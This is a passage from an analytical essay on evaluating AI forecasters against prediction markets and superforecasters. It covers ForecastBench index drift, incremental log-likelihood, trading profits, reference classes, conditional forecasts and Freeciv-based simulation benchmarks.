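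Good Judgment's remaining complaint is that some AI systems may be copying market prices. The difficulty adjustment can't show whether they are, because it depends only on a forecast's accuracy, not its source.

### A falling index from unchanged forecasts

In April 2026, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. By 10 August, the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although they hadn't made a forecast since July 2024. Dominus traced the fall to the average question difficulty that the index's formula adds back.

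| Market questions | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' Brier score minus the market's | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty added back | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Adjusted Brier score | 0.039 | 0.060 |
| Published Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The average difficulty covers all resolved market questions, including the thousands that the superforecasters never answered. As new questions resolved, this average rose by 37% and the superforecasters' index fell. Dominus calculated the August average from the published index and checked it against the institute's difficulty file. The two values were 0.0768 and 0.0769.

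The drift can't change the order of forecasters on market questions, because the formula adds the same number to everyone's score, so it doesn't explain how Cassi's system overtook the superforecasters. But it does mean that index values from different dates can't be compared, and it changes how large a gap looks in percentage terms. In April, Good Judgment converted the index back into Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059 and concluded that the best AI system's error was about 50% larger. With August's average difficulty, the same forecasts would have scored about 0.060 and 0.079, making the error only about a third larger. The difference of 0.020 is safer to quote because it stays the same on any date.

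### Does the adjustment favour either side?

For market questions, the comparison with the superforecasters assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, which was false in the running example. Dominus tested this assumption on 423,396 resolved forecasts. If it held, the average forecaster's Brier score would be 0.10 higher on a question where the market's was 0.10 higher. It was actually 0.067 higher. The adjustment subtracts the full 0.10, so the average forecaster looks 0.033 better on the harder question.

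Part of this could be a statistical artefact, because a market's Brier score on a single question depends partly on luck. If the price was 90% and the event didn't happen, the market scores 0.81, and a forecaster who said 80% beats it with 0.64, even if 90% was the better forecast. Dominus therefore also grouped the questions by how far the market price was from 50%, which doesn't depend on the outcome. The pattern remained, with forecasters doing best relative to the market when the price was close to 50%. The gap between the extreme groups was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' overall advantage over the market.

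A forecaster whose questions had prices near 50% could therefore gain an unearned advantage. The superforecasters and the AI systems answered different mixes of questions, but this made almost no difference. The superforecasters had more questions with moderately uncertain prices and fewer with nearly certain ones, and the effects largely cancelled out. Strong forecasters' results also varied less with the price, by 0.013 between the extreme groups. Correcting for the mix moved the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favour.

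This check covers only market questions, which are half of the overall score, and it measures difficulty only by the market price. It also assumes that markets were as good a reference in 2026 as in 2024. An AI system that beats the market by as much as the superforecasters did is a better forecaster than they were if prices have become more accurate since then, and a worse one if the newer questions come from less accurate markets. On the dataset questions, the comparison still depends entirely on the chain of intermediate models.

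New human forecasts would test these assumptions directly. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Good Judgment argues that another single round would only "reset the clock", and prefers a continuing contest in which people and AI systems answer the same questions and can update their forecasts.

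## Does an AI forecast add anything to the market price?

Suppose a prediction market prices every negotiation in the running example at 0.50 and every question about a head of government at 0.10, as the category forecaster does. The situation forecaster has a worse Brier score than this market, so nobody should use its forecasts instead of the prices. But using both works much better than using the prices alone. Among negotiations priced at 0.50, those the situation forecaster puts at 0.60 succeed 80% of the time, and those it puts at 0.40 succeed 20%.

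| Group of questions | Market price | Situation forecaster | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A, promising | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Kind A, unpromising | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Kind B | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| **Brier score** | **0.170** | **0.176** | **0.125** |
| **Log loss** | **0.509** | **0.542** | **0.413** |

The best combination lowers the log loss by 0.096 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) compared with the price alone. This reduction is the situation forecaster's incremental information. It means that the probability the combination gives the actual outcome is typically about 1.1 times the probability the price gives it.

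### When a worse forecast improves a better one

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when this is possible. Let g be the price, f the forecast and o the outcome. A simple way to combine the first two is to start at the price and move some fraction λ of the way toward the forecast, which gives g + λ(f − g). The best λ, and the resulting improvement in the Brier score, are

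λ = M/A and improvement = M²/A

Here M is the average of (f − g)(o − g), and A is the average of (f − g)². M is positive if the outcome tends to lie on the same side of the price as the forecast. The condition doesn't include the forecaster's own accuracy.

On the negotiations in the example, the forecast is always 0.10 from the price, and the outcome rate is 0.30 from the price in the same direction. M is therefore 0.03, A is 0.01 and the best λ is 3, which turns a forecast of 0.60 into 0.80. On the heads of government, the forecast is 0.25 above a price that already matches the outcome rate, so M and the best λ are both zero. If all hundred questions share one λ, its best value is 0.41, which improves the Brier score only to 0.164. A user therefore needs to know for which kinds of question the forecast adds to the price.

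The gain also depends on the price. If the market had already priced the promising negotiations at 0.80 and the unpromising ones at 0.20, the same forecasts would have added nothing. The constant forecaster adds nothing to either market.

### Incremental log-likelihood and its bias

A common way to measure the gain is a logistic regression that predicts the probability of yes, P, from the price and the forecast:

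ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ ln(g/(1 − g)) + β₂ ln(f/(1 − f))

We fit this equation twice, first with the price alone and then with the price and the AI forecast, each time choosing the coefficients that give the best log score. The incremental log-likelihood is the improvement in the average log score from the first fit to the second. Because the first fit can correct prices that are generally too extreme or not extreme enough, the forecaster gets no credit for that correction.

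The regression weights are a poor guide to how much each source contributes. In the example, the forecast gets a weight of 3.42 and the price only 0.04, although the price alone lowers the log loss from 0.611 to 0.509. The situation forecaster's numbers already separate negotiations from heads of government, so the price adds little to them. With real data, the weights are also unstable. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* estimated the forecast's weight for each model on random halves of the questions. The models' rankings by weight on the two halves had an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score.

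Incremental log-likelihood tends to overstate what a forecast adds, because a regression can always fit past outcomes slightly better with an extra column of numbers, even random ones. With N questions, a worthless forecast produces an average gain of about 1/(2N) nats, so the usual correction subtracts that amount. For the hundred questions in the example, the correction reduces the gain from 0.096 to 0.091. For 50 questions, the correction is 0.010, which could easily exceed a real gain.

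The correction removes the bias but not the noise. If the questions are independent, detecting a true gain with 80% probability at the 5% significance level requires about 45 questions for a gain of 0.09 nats, 390 for 0.01 and 3,900 for 0.001.

### The score for repeating the price

ForecastBench shows most forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus calculated the score for submitting this price unchanged. On 11 August 2026, that score was 70.9 on the Brier Index, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better. Submitting the price from the due date would have scored 72.3.

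Dominus also tested whether each of 527 forecasters differed from the market by more than chance would explain. With so many tests, a few forecasters would seem to beat the market by luck, so Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 forecasters were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the market price they were shown. However, the test uses ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which compare forecasters with a newer price, from the date the forecasts were due. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 on 3,175 questions, against 0.0843 for the displayed price. Some of the 442 may therefore have roughly matched the price they saw, although a system with web search could have looked up the newer one.

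Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) did beat the market before the correction. Dominus argues that these p-values need no correction because other people had singled out both entries beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled out its system in July for a high score that came from many of the same forecasts.

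The 442 may still have had something to add to the market price. The situation forecaster in the example also scores worse than the market, so with enough questions the same kind of test would group it with the 442.

### What models do with a price they can see

ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the displayed price in the prompt. According to Dominus, seeing the price raised the models' scores by a median of about 16 points on the Brier Index, from 51.5 to 68.1. The models did little better than a forecaster that always says 50% when they didn't see the price, and even when they saw it, they would have scored higher by repeating it unchanged.

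Alur and colleagues found that, on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, AI forecasts were more accurate than the market price only with search. The price alone had a Brier score of 0.096. A model without search scored 0.116, or 0.103 if it saw the price, so its changes made the price less accurate. With search, the system scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it.

Showing a model the market price can improve its score while reducing what its forecast adds to the price. When Tiwari and colleagues showed models the existing forecast, the models' Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098. But the improvement available from combining the models' forecasts with the existing one fell by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007, and the two became much more strongly correlated. Anyone planning to combine a model with a market should therefore consider getting the model's forecast before showing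 it the price, if they show it at all. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* found no such fall in a similar comparison, but the models' measured contribution was already so close to zero that a fall would have been hard to detect.

A close match between forecasts and the market price doesn't prove copying. Nine of the forecast sets that Dominus examined had a correlation above 0.99 with the price, and one anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of it on 67% of questions. That entry may have copied the displayed price or looked up a live one, but it could also have reached similar numbers independently. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where most sensible forecasts will be close together. The superforecasters also saw the displayed price, and one wrote that 36% was "about right".

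### Almost nothing from models, much more from superforecasters

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* applied the regression to 25 rounds of ForecastBench, from July 2024 to May 2026. The models' average gain was 0.0046 nats before the correction for small samples and 0.0012 after it, so they typically improved the probability of the actual outcome by about a tenth of one percent. Newer models did no better. Those released by mid-2024 averaged 0.0014 nats, and those released in 2026 averaged −0.0024. (A negative value means that the gain was smaller than a worthless forecast would produce on average.)

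The preprint analyzed the 23 superforecasters in the July 2024 round who had each answered at least 20 market questions, covering 56 different questions in total. Their average gain after correction was 0.091 nats, about 75 times the models' and the same as the situation forecaster's in the example. On the same 56 questions, 130 model configurations averaged −0.003 nats, so the superforecasters' advantage doesn't come from having answered different questions.

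The 75-fold ratio is very uncertain because the human figure depends on how 56 events turned out. The 95% interval for the gap on the shared questions runs from 0.004 to 0.177 nats, so the true gap could be tiny or twice the estimate. A new superforecaster round would narrow the interval.

The market price that the preprint used was probably also out of date. It had a Brier score of 0.131 on the 56 questions, while the due-date price that Dominus used scored 0.100 on almost the same set. The preprint most likely used the displayed price, which was ten days older. The superforecasters' median beat the older price by 0.044 and the newer one by only 0.017, so more than half of their lead over the older price may come from having ten more days of public news.

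This also affects the comparison with the models, most of which could not search for that news. Some rounds included outside teams' systems that had research tools, and these averaged 0.0040 nats. According to the preprint, this result is fragile because it falls to about zero without the best single round. The near-zero average is therefore good evidence about language models working alone, but weak evidence about systems like Cassi's. The preprint has not been reviewed, but anyone can check its calculations against public data.

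Part of the superforecasters' gain may come from correcting known biases in market prices, such as the overpricing of long shots. The regression already allows for simple biases. The preprint also tried a more flexible correction, but there were too few questions for it to work, and that correction gave even the models an apparent gain of 0.05 nats.

### Combinations that improved on the price

Two studies found that AI forecasts could improve on a market or crowd forecast, even though the AI was less accurate by itself.

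| Questions | Existing forecast | AI alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, heavily traded markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 |
| Alur and colleagues, ForecastBench markets | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| Tiwari and colleagues, nine sources | 0.0757 | 0.0946 | 0.0732 |

Alur and colleagues took 322 heavily traded markets that resolved in April and May 2025 and had their system forecast each one as of five different dates. They found the weighted average of the market price and the AI forecast that had the best Brier score. The AI forecast got a weight of 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47. On the 76 ForecastBench questions, where their system beat the price, the AI forecast got most of the weight, and adding the price didn't help.

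The improvement of about 0.005 on the harder questions is direct evidence that a system with search can add something to a busy market. But the 1,610 forecasts cover only 322 outcomes. The comparison is also with the raw price, so part of the gain may come from correcting a bias in the price. A few leaked answers could also contribute. If the system had found the answers to 2% of the questions when the market price was 50%, giving it a third of the weight would by itself improve the combination by about 0.003. In the live test, which rules out leaks, the system's score of 0.100 was better than the market's 0.111, but chance could easily explain that difference on 64 questions.

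Tiwari and colleagues tested four fairly small models without search, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, on 4,974 past questions from markets, forecasting crowds and public datasets. They compared the models with existing forecasts, using a statistical model's forecasts for the dataset questions, which have no market. The best language model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but combining all four models with those forecasts improved on the existing forecasts' score by 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The researchers had already corrected the existing forecasts for calibration, so that correction doesn't account for the gain.

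The gain on Polymarket was only 0.0004, and its interval included zero. The gain was about ten times as large on Manifold, another prediction market, and larger still on INFER, a forecasting site. The best weight for the language models fell as more people took part, from 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the fewest participants to 0.03 in the quarter with the most. These results are consistent with the preprint's finding that models alone add almost nothing to a well-informed price. A final test on 1,173 later questions gave a similar overall gain of 0.0023, but its interval also included zero.

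*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found a gain with a different method, in markets on whether someone will use particular words. The model started from the market price and revised it in light of written evidence. A cautious mixture of the market price and the revised forecast consistently beat the price alone.

### Foresight Arena's score against the market

*Foresight Arena* ranks agents by an "Alpha Score", the market's Brier score minus the agent's. An agent that copies the market price scores zero. The score measures whether an agent beats the market, but it doesn't show whether the agent adds anything to the market price. In the example, the situation forecaster's Alpha Score against the market is −0.006.

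As the paper points out, splitting the Alpha Score into Murphy's terms gives more information than the score alone. The situation forecaster has 0.045 more resolution than the market but 0.051 more calibration error, so its Alpha Score is −0.006. A user could correct the calibration error and keep the extra resolution. An agent with less resolution than the market may also add information to the price if it can distinguish between cases that the market prices alike.

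The paper also calculates how many questions it takes to show that an agent beats the market. If the true probability is q, the price is b and the agent says p, the variance of the Alpha Score on one question is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². Bolder disagreement with the market therefore makes the result noisier. For an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage α in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of questions needed is

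n = (2.487/α)² × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

The paper assumes that q is 0.5 and that the agent typically differs from the price by 0.15, regardless of its advantage. Fixing this distance is pessimistic for an agent with a small advantage. If an agent is calibrated and has taken the price into account, its expected advantage equals its average squared distance from the price, so an agent with a small advantage also stays close to the price. The last column of the table assumes this kind of agent instead.

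| True advantage in Brier score | Questions needed, always 0.15 from the price | Questions needed, calibrated agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 348 | 309 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 619 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 1,237 |

Both calculations assume that the questions are independent. Ten markets on the same election contain less information than ten unrelated ones, so the number of questions required may be higher.

The formula also applies to the superforecasters' lead of 0.017 over the due-date price. The market's Brier score was 0.100, so q(1 − q) probably averaged about 0.1 on those questions, which reduces the noise. Detecting such a lead reliably would still take about 140 questions, and only 57 of the superforecasters' questions have resolved.

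### Trading profits

A trader who consistently makes money on a prediction market seems to know something the price doesn't reflect. In September 2026, the Hindustan Times reported that the startup FutureSearch had made 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. A developer at Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions a founder who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. The author believed these claims but acknowledged that luck could explain the stock-market result.

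Profits are mathematically linked to incremental information. A trader who follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, multiplies their money on each bet by their own probability for the actual outcome divided by the market's. Ignoring fees and the effect of the bets on the price, the logarithm of their wealth therefore grows by their log score advantage over the market. Turning $35 into $1.94 million requires a total advantage of 10.9 nats, which would take about 120 bets at 0.09 nats per bet, or about 11,000 at 0.001 nats. Astral Codex Ten says that AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week, so even this fortune might not require much information per question.

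Luck alone might explain the Preseen developer's success. If every price were fair, a bettor's chance of ever multiplying their money by 55,000 would be at most 1 in 55,000. Among 100,000 people who gambled that boldly, one or two might succeed by luck, and journalists would hear about them rather than the others. Far fewer people than that develop AI forecasters, so luck is not the most obvious explanation, but it is hard to judge without records of all the bets and of other developers' results. Preseen itself finished outside the top five in the summer Metaculus Cup.

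*Foresight Arena* cites Prediction Arena, an experiment that didn't select winners, in which six leading models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. These losses don't prove that the models lacked information, because a trader with good probabilities can still lose by betting too much or at the wrong time.

Speed can also produce profits without better judgement. If a court publishes a ruling and the market takes five minutes to react, a program that reads the ruling in seconds can buy at the old price. A program can also profit without forecasting anything when Kalshi and Polymarket have different prices for the same event. The Preseen developer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat his result because his AI had already taken the limited easy money on Kalshi. This suggests he was exploiting obvious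 mispricing, although an AI may still need good judgement to recognise it.

### Ruling out copied prices and faster news

A forecaster that reliably adds information to a market price must be doing more than copying the price or relying on base rates the price already reflects. In the example, the category forecaster adds nothing to a market whose prices match its forecasts, however good its Brier score is.

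An AI forecast that adds to the market price could still be copying a newer price. Suppose the market in the example priced every negotiation at 0.50 ten days before forecasts were due, then moved to 0.80 or 0.20 as drafts of the agreements appeared. Anyone who copied the new prices would add 0.096 nats to the old ones. This could also happen on ForecastBench, where the due-date price beats the displayed one by 0.0076 in Brier score. That is three times the gain that Tiwari and colleagues found from combining forecasts, though on different questions. *Foresight Arena* avoids this problem by using the market price at the forecast deadline as its reference.

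The models that Tiwari and colleagues tested couldn't have used faster news, because they had no search and their training data ended before the forecast dates. Unless some answers leaked into that data, whatever the models added to the market price must have come from general knowledge. This could include base rates that a small crowd had overlooked, which would explain why the gain nearly disappeared in busier markets. So when a forecast adds information to the price, we can rule out public base rates as the source only if the price already reflects them, which is more likely in a busy market.

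If traders have already worked out which negotiations are promising, a forecaster that works it out independently will add nothing to their prices, so adding nothing isn't evidence that a forecaster lacks understanding.

A scorer could repeat the regression with later prices to separate good judgement from speed. If a forecast adds information to the price at the time it was made but not to the price an hour later, the forecaster probably just reacted to news faster. If it still adds information to the price a week later, speed is a much less likely explanation, because other traders have had a week to read the same reports.

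## What kinds of question would make a score depend on understanding a situation?

Comparing forecasts with later market prices can help rule out copying and faster access to news as explanations for a good score, but no calculation can detect understanding that the questions don't require. If past monthly figures predict the next one as well as anything can, a forecaster that understands the country will score no better than one that uses only those figures.

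### The dispute over dataset and one-off questions

The Forecasting Research Institute thinks language models may have an advantage over people on ForecastBench's dataset questions, which reward looking up a lot of data and establishing base rates. It writes that market questions "often require judgment about novel, one-off events", so the institute considered it significant when an AI system overtook the superforecasters on them.

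Good Judgment agrees about the dataset questions but calls some of the market questions, such as those about commodity prices or casualties in an ongoing conflict, "dataset questions in market clothing". In July 2026, it pointed to two of the institute's own examples of market questions, whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster could forecast either fairly well using a sports database or a temperature series, so a question's source is a poor guide to what it tests. A good score on market questions also doesn't necessarily show judgment, since Dominus found no entry that demonstrably beat the market price.

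Good Judgment's evidence that people have better judgment is thin. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many participants in a survey published in February 2026 thought AI struggled with geopolitical questions where data are sparse, but these are opinions, not test results. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times comparison in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions, while superforecasters have consistently beaten it. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the probability at 100% and the market's probability was in the low 90s, so their advantage in Brier score on that decision was less than 0.01. Interest-rate decisions also happen eight times a year, so they are hardly novel.

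In Telling the Future (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, accepts that AI systems generally have worse judgment than people, but he now thinks judgment matters less than he used to believe. He says people often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour and base almost every part of a forecast on explicit historical frequencies. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents.

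Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests another reason why judgment might add little to a score. Prediction markets may be somewhat better than other methods at forecasting whether the US will bomb Iran this year, but this improvement may be small compared with the benefit of knowing that the country is Iran and not Canada.

De Neufville and Good Judgment could both be right. If base rates account for most of the accuracy on typical questions, an AI system can forecast very well without much judgment, and its score will be little evidence of how it would do on the questions where judgment matters.

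### Is choosing a reference class a form of understanding?

One could reply that using base rates well already requires understanding the situation, because someone has to decide which past cases are comparable. Two forecasts that went wrong help to test this.

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026), by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch, tested AI systems on 1,417 questions from October 2025, with a frozen collection of about 15 million documents to search. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of four standard models, with a Brier score of 0.131. The researchers also built a stronger forecaster, which scored 0.119 on a slightly smaller set of questions. Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 questions on which Opus had done badly, either in absolute terms or compared with the stronger forecaster, and found serious errors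 of strategic reasoning on 24. Many of these errors were about what political or business leaders wanted, or whether they would do what they had said.

The first case was a Brazilian bill on recycling and reuse. The lower house had repeatedly scheduled a vote in 2025 without holding one, and Opus gave approval by the end of the year a 30% chance. The house approved the bill on 29 October, 12 days before Brazil opened COP30, the UN climate summit. None of Opus's 17 searches mentioned the summit. The stronger forecaster identified it as a strong reason for the government to want the bill passed, and forecast 70%. In a second run, Opus came across the summit but still forecast only 35%, mainly because of the record of delays.

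A reference class such as stalled environmental bills in countries about to host a climate summit could have corrected this forecast. But to choose that class, a forecaster would already have had to understand why the government now wanted the bill, and the class has too few members to give a reliable rate.

The second case is less favourable to the reply. The question was whether the union of Nigerian university lecturers, who had begun a two-week warning strike, would declare another long strike before the end of the year. Opus gave a probability of 72%, because the union president had threatened that the next strike would be "total" and most recent warning strikes had led to indefinite ones. The stronger forecaster gave 30%, partly because the two sides had made progress on five of seven demands. It also took into account that the union usually gave the government several weeks' grace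 after suspending a warning strike, and that universities close for Christmas. The union suspended its strike on 22 October and signed an agreement in December.

Reading the president's threat as a bargaining move would have helped Opus. A longer table of past strikes would also have helped, and Opus could have used it without understanding the union.

Both cases come from a sample whose selection depended on the outcomes. The experts didn't review questions on which Opus disagreed with the stronger forecaster and turned out to be right, so some of the apparent errors may have been reasonable forecasts that turned out wrong by chance.

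A forecaster can therefore show understanding by choosing a reference class, but not by using one someone else chose, and the probability alone doesn't show which they did. A scorer can avoid this problem by choosing the class in advance, giving every forecaster its base rate, and measuring what each adds to it.

### Ten pairs of coalition negotiations

Another way to hold the base rate fixed is to compare similar cases that ended differently. Suppose a researcher arranges twenty past negotiations over forming a coalition government into ten pairs. The two negotiations in a pair involve a similar number of parties and have the same time left before the deadline, but one succeeded and the other failed. The forecaster sees each case separately, with the news available at that point, and gives a probability of success. It gets one point for each pair in which it gave the successful negotiation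 the higher probability, and half a point for a tie.

A forecaster that gives every coalition negotiation the same probability scores exactly 5, and one that guesses at random averages 5. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong guesses, ten have nine right and one has all ten right, so the chance of scoring 9 or more by guessing is 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. The chance of scoring 8 or more is 5.5%, so 9 is a sensible pass mark.

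The situation forecaster in the running example would often fail this test. If each pair contains one random success and one random failure from its fifty negotiations, the success has an 80% chance of being a promising negotiation, and the failure has an 80% chance of being an unpromising one. The forecaster orders 64% of pairs correctly and 4% incorrectly, and ties on the rest. If a coin toss settles the ties, the forecaster averages 8 points out of 10 but scores 9 or more only 38% of the time. With thirty pairs and a pass mark of 22, it would pass 87% of the time, while a guesser would pass less than 1% of the time.

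The protocol controls for the base rate of coalition negotiations in general. Like the area under the ROC curve, it also ignores calibration.

Matching the pairs this way doesn't control for a more detailed table, such as the earlier one based on mediators and published drafts, which would also average 8 points. The researcher could match the pairs on those two features as well, or enter the table as a competitor and see whether anyone beats it.

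Selecting cases by their outcomes causes other problems. Someone who knows how the talks ended has to build the pairs, and may describe the failed ones in gloomier terms or pick failures that were obvious from the start. The protocol also leaves out pairs in which both negotiations succeeded or both failed, so it doesn't test whether a forecaster can recognise a year in which nobody will reach a deal.

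A researcher would avoid the first problem by forming the pairs before anyone knows the outcomes, then scoring only the pairs whose outcomes differ. If half of all negotiations succeed, the outcomes will differ in about half the pairs, so ten usable pairs would require about twenty. A tenth of heads of government lose office, so the outcomes would differ in only 18% of pairs, and ten usable pairs would require about 56.

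Waiting also prevents the most serious problem with past cases: the model may already know the answers. A model that remembered the outcomes of four pairs and guessed the other six would score 9 or more about 11% of the time, ten times as often as a pure guesser. Freezing the search results doesn't prevent this. Liptay and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, appeared to use later knowledge on the October 2025 questions. In *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, Wen and Gui masked the descriptions of 24 past events, but they acknowledge that masking only partly controls leakage. For similar reasons, *AI Forecasting in 2026* doesn't accept tests on resolved questions as conclusive evidence that a bot equals superforecasters.

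### Departures from the status quo

A forecaster that relies on past frequencies should have most trouble when something breaks the pattern. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) describes this problem in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. Models can do well by extending trends, but they fail when they are too confident that those trends will continue, since a war or change of regime may interrupt them. In one of the paper's results, cited by Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) in *ForecastBench-Sim*, a model had to name a level for each civilization's treasury with only a 10% chance that the true figure would fall below it. At the longest horizons, about half of the true figures fell below the named level.

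Scoring only the cases in which something changed would be a mistake, however. In the running example, five of the fifty heads of government lose office. On those five questions alone, the situation forecaster has a Brier score of 0.42 and the category forecaster 0.81, although neither can distinguish one leader from another. A forecaster that always predicted that the leader would lose office would score best.

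Sometimes skill means expecting no change. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung toward expecting the US central bank to stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment reports that Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right.

A better test would select questions by a disruption that forecasters can see in advance, such as a bank collapse or an approaching summit, and include cases where nothing changed afterwards. It would test for an error that Liptay and colleagues list for Opus, applying a base rate too strictly after something has disrupted the process behind it. Questions could also be matched in pairs by disruption. For example, two governments might each lose a coalition partner, but only one might fall.

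### Distant deadlines

Long-range questions make some shortcuts less useful because news reports can't yet have nearly settled the answer. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years over hundreds of questions, so luck is unlikely to explain their general advantage. But they also worked in elite teams, so they may have had more information as well as better insight.

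Knowing base rates is still an advantage when the deadline is distant, and may be a bigger one. Knowledge about today's negotiators matters less if they may have left office by the deadline, so an honest forecast moves closer to the historical frequency.

Overall accuracy at long range can also mislead. In Freeciv, Lee and colleagues found that nine models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, so at 210 turns the models' calibration error must have been larger than their resolution on average. But we can't infer from this how well they could still separate events that happened from those that didn't. To assess insight, a scorer would need to measure discrimination separately at each horizon, among questions of one kind.

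### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely an event is if something else happens first. One could ask whether a negotiation will succeed if the mediator stays, and again if the mediator resigns. The parties and the deadline are the same in both questions, so a forecaster that knows only the base rate for such negotiations will give the same answer twice.

Astral Codex Ten writes, after talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, that when the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones and seemed not to grasp the concept fully. This account is second-hand and gives no figures, and models have changed a great deal since. A forecasting researcher wrote in *World modeling the US vs Anthropic standoff on Claude Fable* that, as far as they could tell, nobody had ever evaluated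 the accuracy of conditional forecasts.

Evidence is lacking partly because a conditional question can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 1.5% chance, a scorer needs about 6,700 questions to get 100 usable ones.

A conditional forecast can be accurate without measuring cause and effect. In an example from FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, Claude Opus 5 put the chance that AI would cause more than $1 billion in damage at 62% if US legislators passed a pause on training the most advanced AI systems by the end of 2026, and at 8% if they didn't. The model attributed the difference to the circumstances in which a pause would pass, rather than to the pause itself. It gave a pause only a 1.5% chance and reasoned that legislators would probably pass one only after a severe shock, which would also make damage more likely.

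Almost exactly these figures could arise even if a pause had no effect at all. Suppose a shock has a 2.2% chance, and damage follows 90% of the time after a shock and 7% of the time otherwise. Legislators pass a pause 44% of the time after a shock and 0.5% of the time otherwise. Then

P(pause) = 0.022 × 0.44 + 0.978 × 0.005 = 0.0146

P(shock, given a pause) = (0.022 × 0.44) / 0.0146 = 0.66

P(damage, given a pause) = 0.66 × 0.90 + 0.34 × 0.07 = 0.62

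The same calculation without a pause gives 0.08. Someone who read the two forecasts as advice would conclude that a pause was dangerous, although in this model pausing makes no difference.

FutureSearch now tells its system to imagine advising a particular person about to make a hard-to-reverse decision, and to forecast the outcome under each option. This sensibly directs attention away from what the decision would reveal about the world. But the company's evidence that this works is that the system's reasoning resembles a good human adviser's. It also cites the underlying forecaster's track record, though a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that the causal estimates are right.

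### Worlds that researchers can run again

In a computer game, researchers can save a position, change one thing and play on from both versions. Lee and colleagues do this with Freeciv. A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts its state at later turns, up to turn 270. For some questions, the researchers switch a civilization's government to a republic or add 500 gold to its treasury, tell the forecaster about the change, and score the forecast against the altered game. Because the researchers make the change themselves, no hidden event can have caused both the change and the outcome.

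In these trials, all nine models forecast the altered game better when told about the change than when not told, but their forecasts could still be poor. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 without a condition and 0.165 with a meaningless one, but 0.360 when the condition was the switch to a republic, so conditional wording alone did not make its forecasts worse. The trials cover only two kinds of change, and Lee and colleagues describe them as demonstrations.

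A game also lets researchers measure how difficult a question is, which is impossible for real events. They could run the same position 100 times with different random numbers. If a city survived in 80 of the runs, a forecast of 0.60 would get a penalty of (0.60 − 0.80)² = 0.04. With a single run, the penalty would be 0.16 if the city survived and 0.36 if it didn't. Lee and colleagues propose scoring forecasts against repeated runs as future work.

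Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran positions in *CivWorldBench*, a benchmark with 475 Freeciv worlds, to find out how much of the future depends on chance. The benchmark also tests what models can add to a base rate. For ten kinds of event, such as the capture of a city, models receive the base rate and score points by improving on its Brier score. An eleventh question, about which civilization will lead, uses the current leader as the reference. The best of eleven models gained 0.025 on average. A forecaster with complete knowledge of the game's state and rules would gain an estimated 0.108, so the best model captured less than a quarter of the available improvement.

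The benchmark also tests whether models can infer things the reports don't state, such as which civilizations are aggressive. GLM-5.3, the best model at forecasting quantities like population, was no better than chance at ranking the civilizations' traits. The reports contain only weak evidence about these traits, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did clearly better than chance with the same evidence.

For predictions about the effect of a change, Li, Yu and colleagues use a score they call capture:

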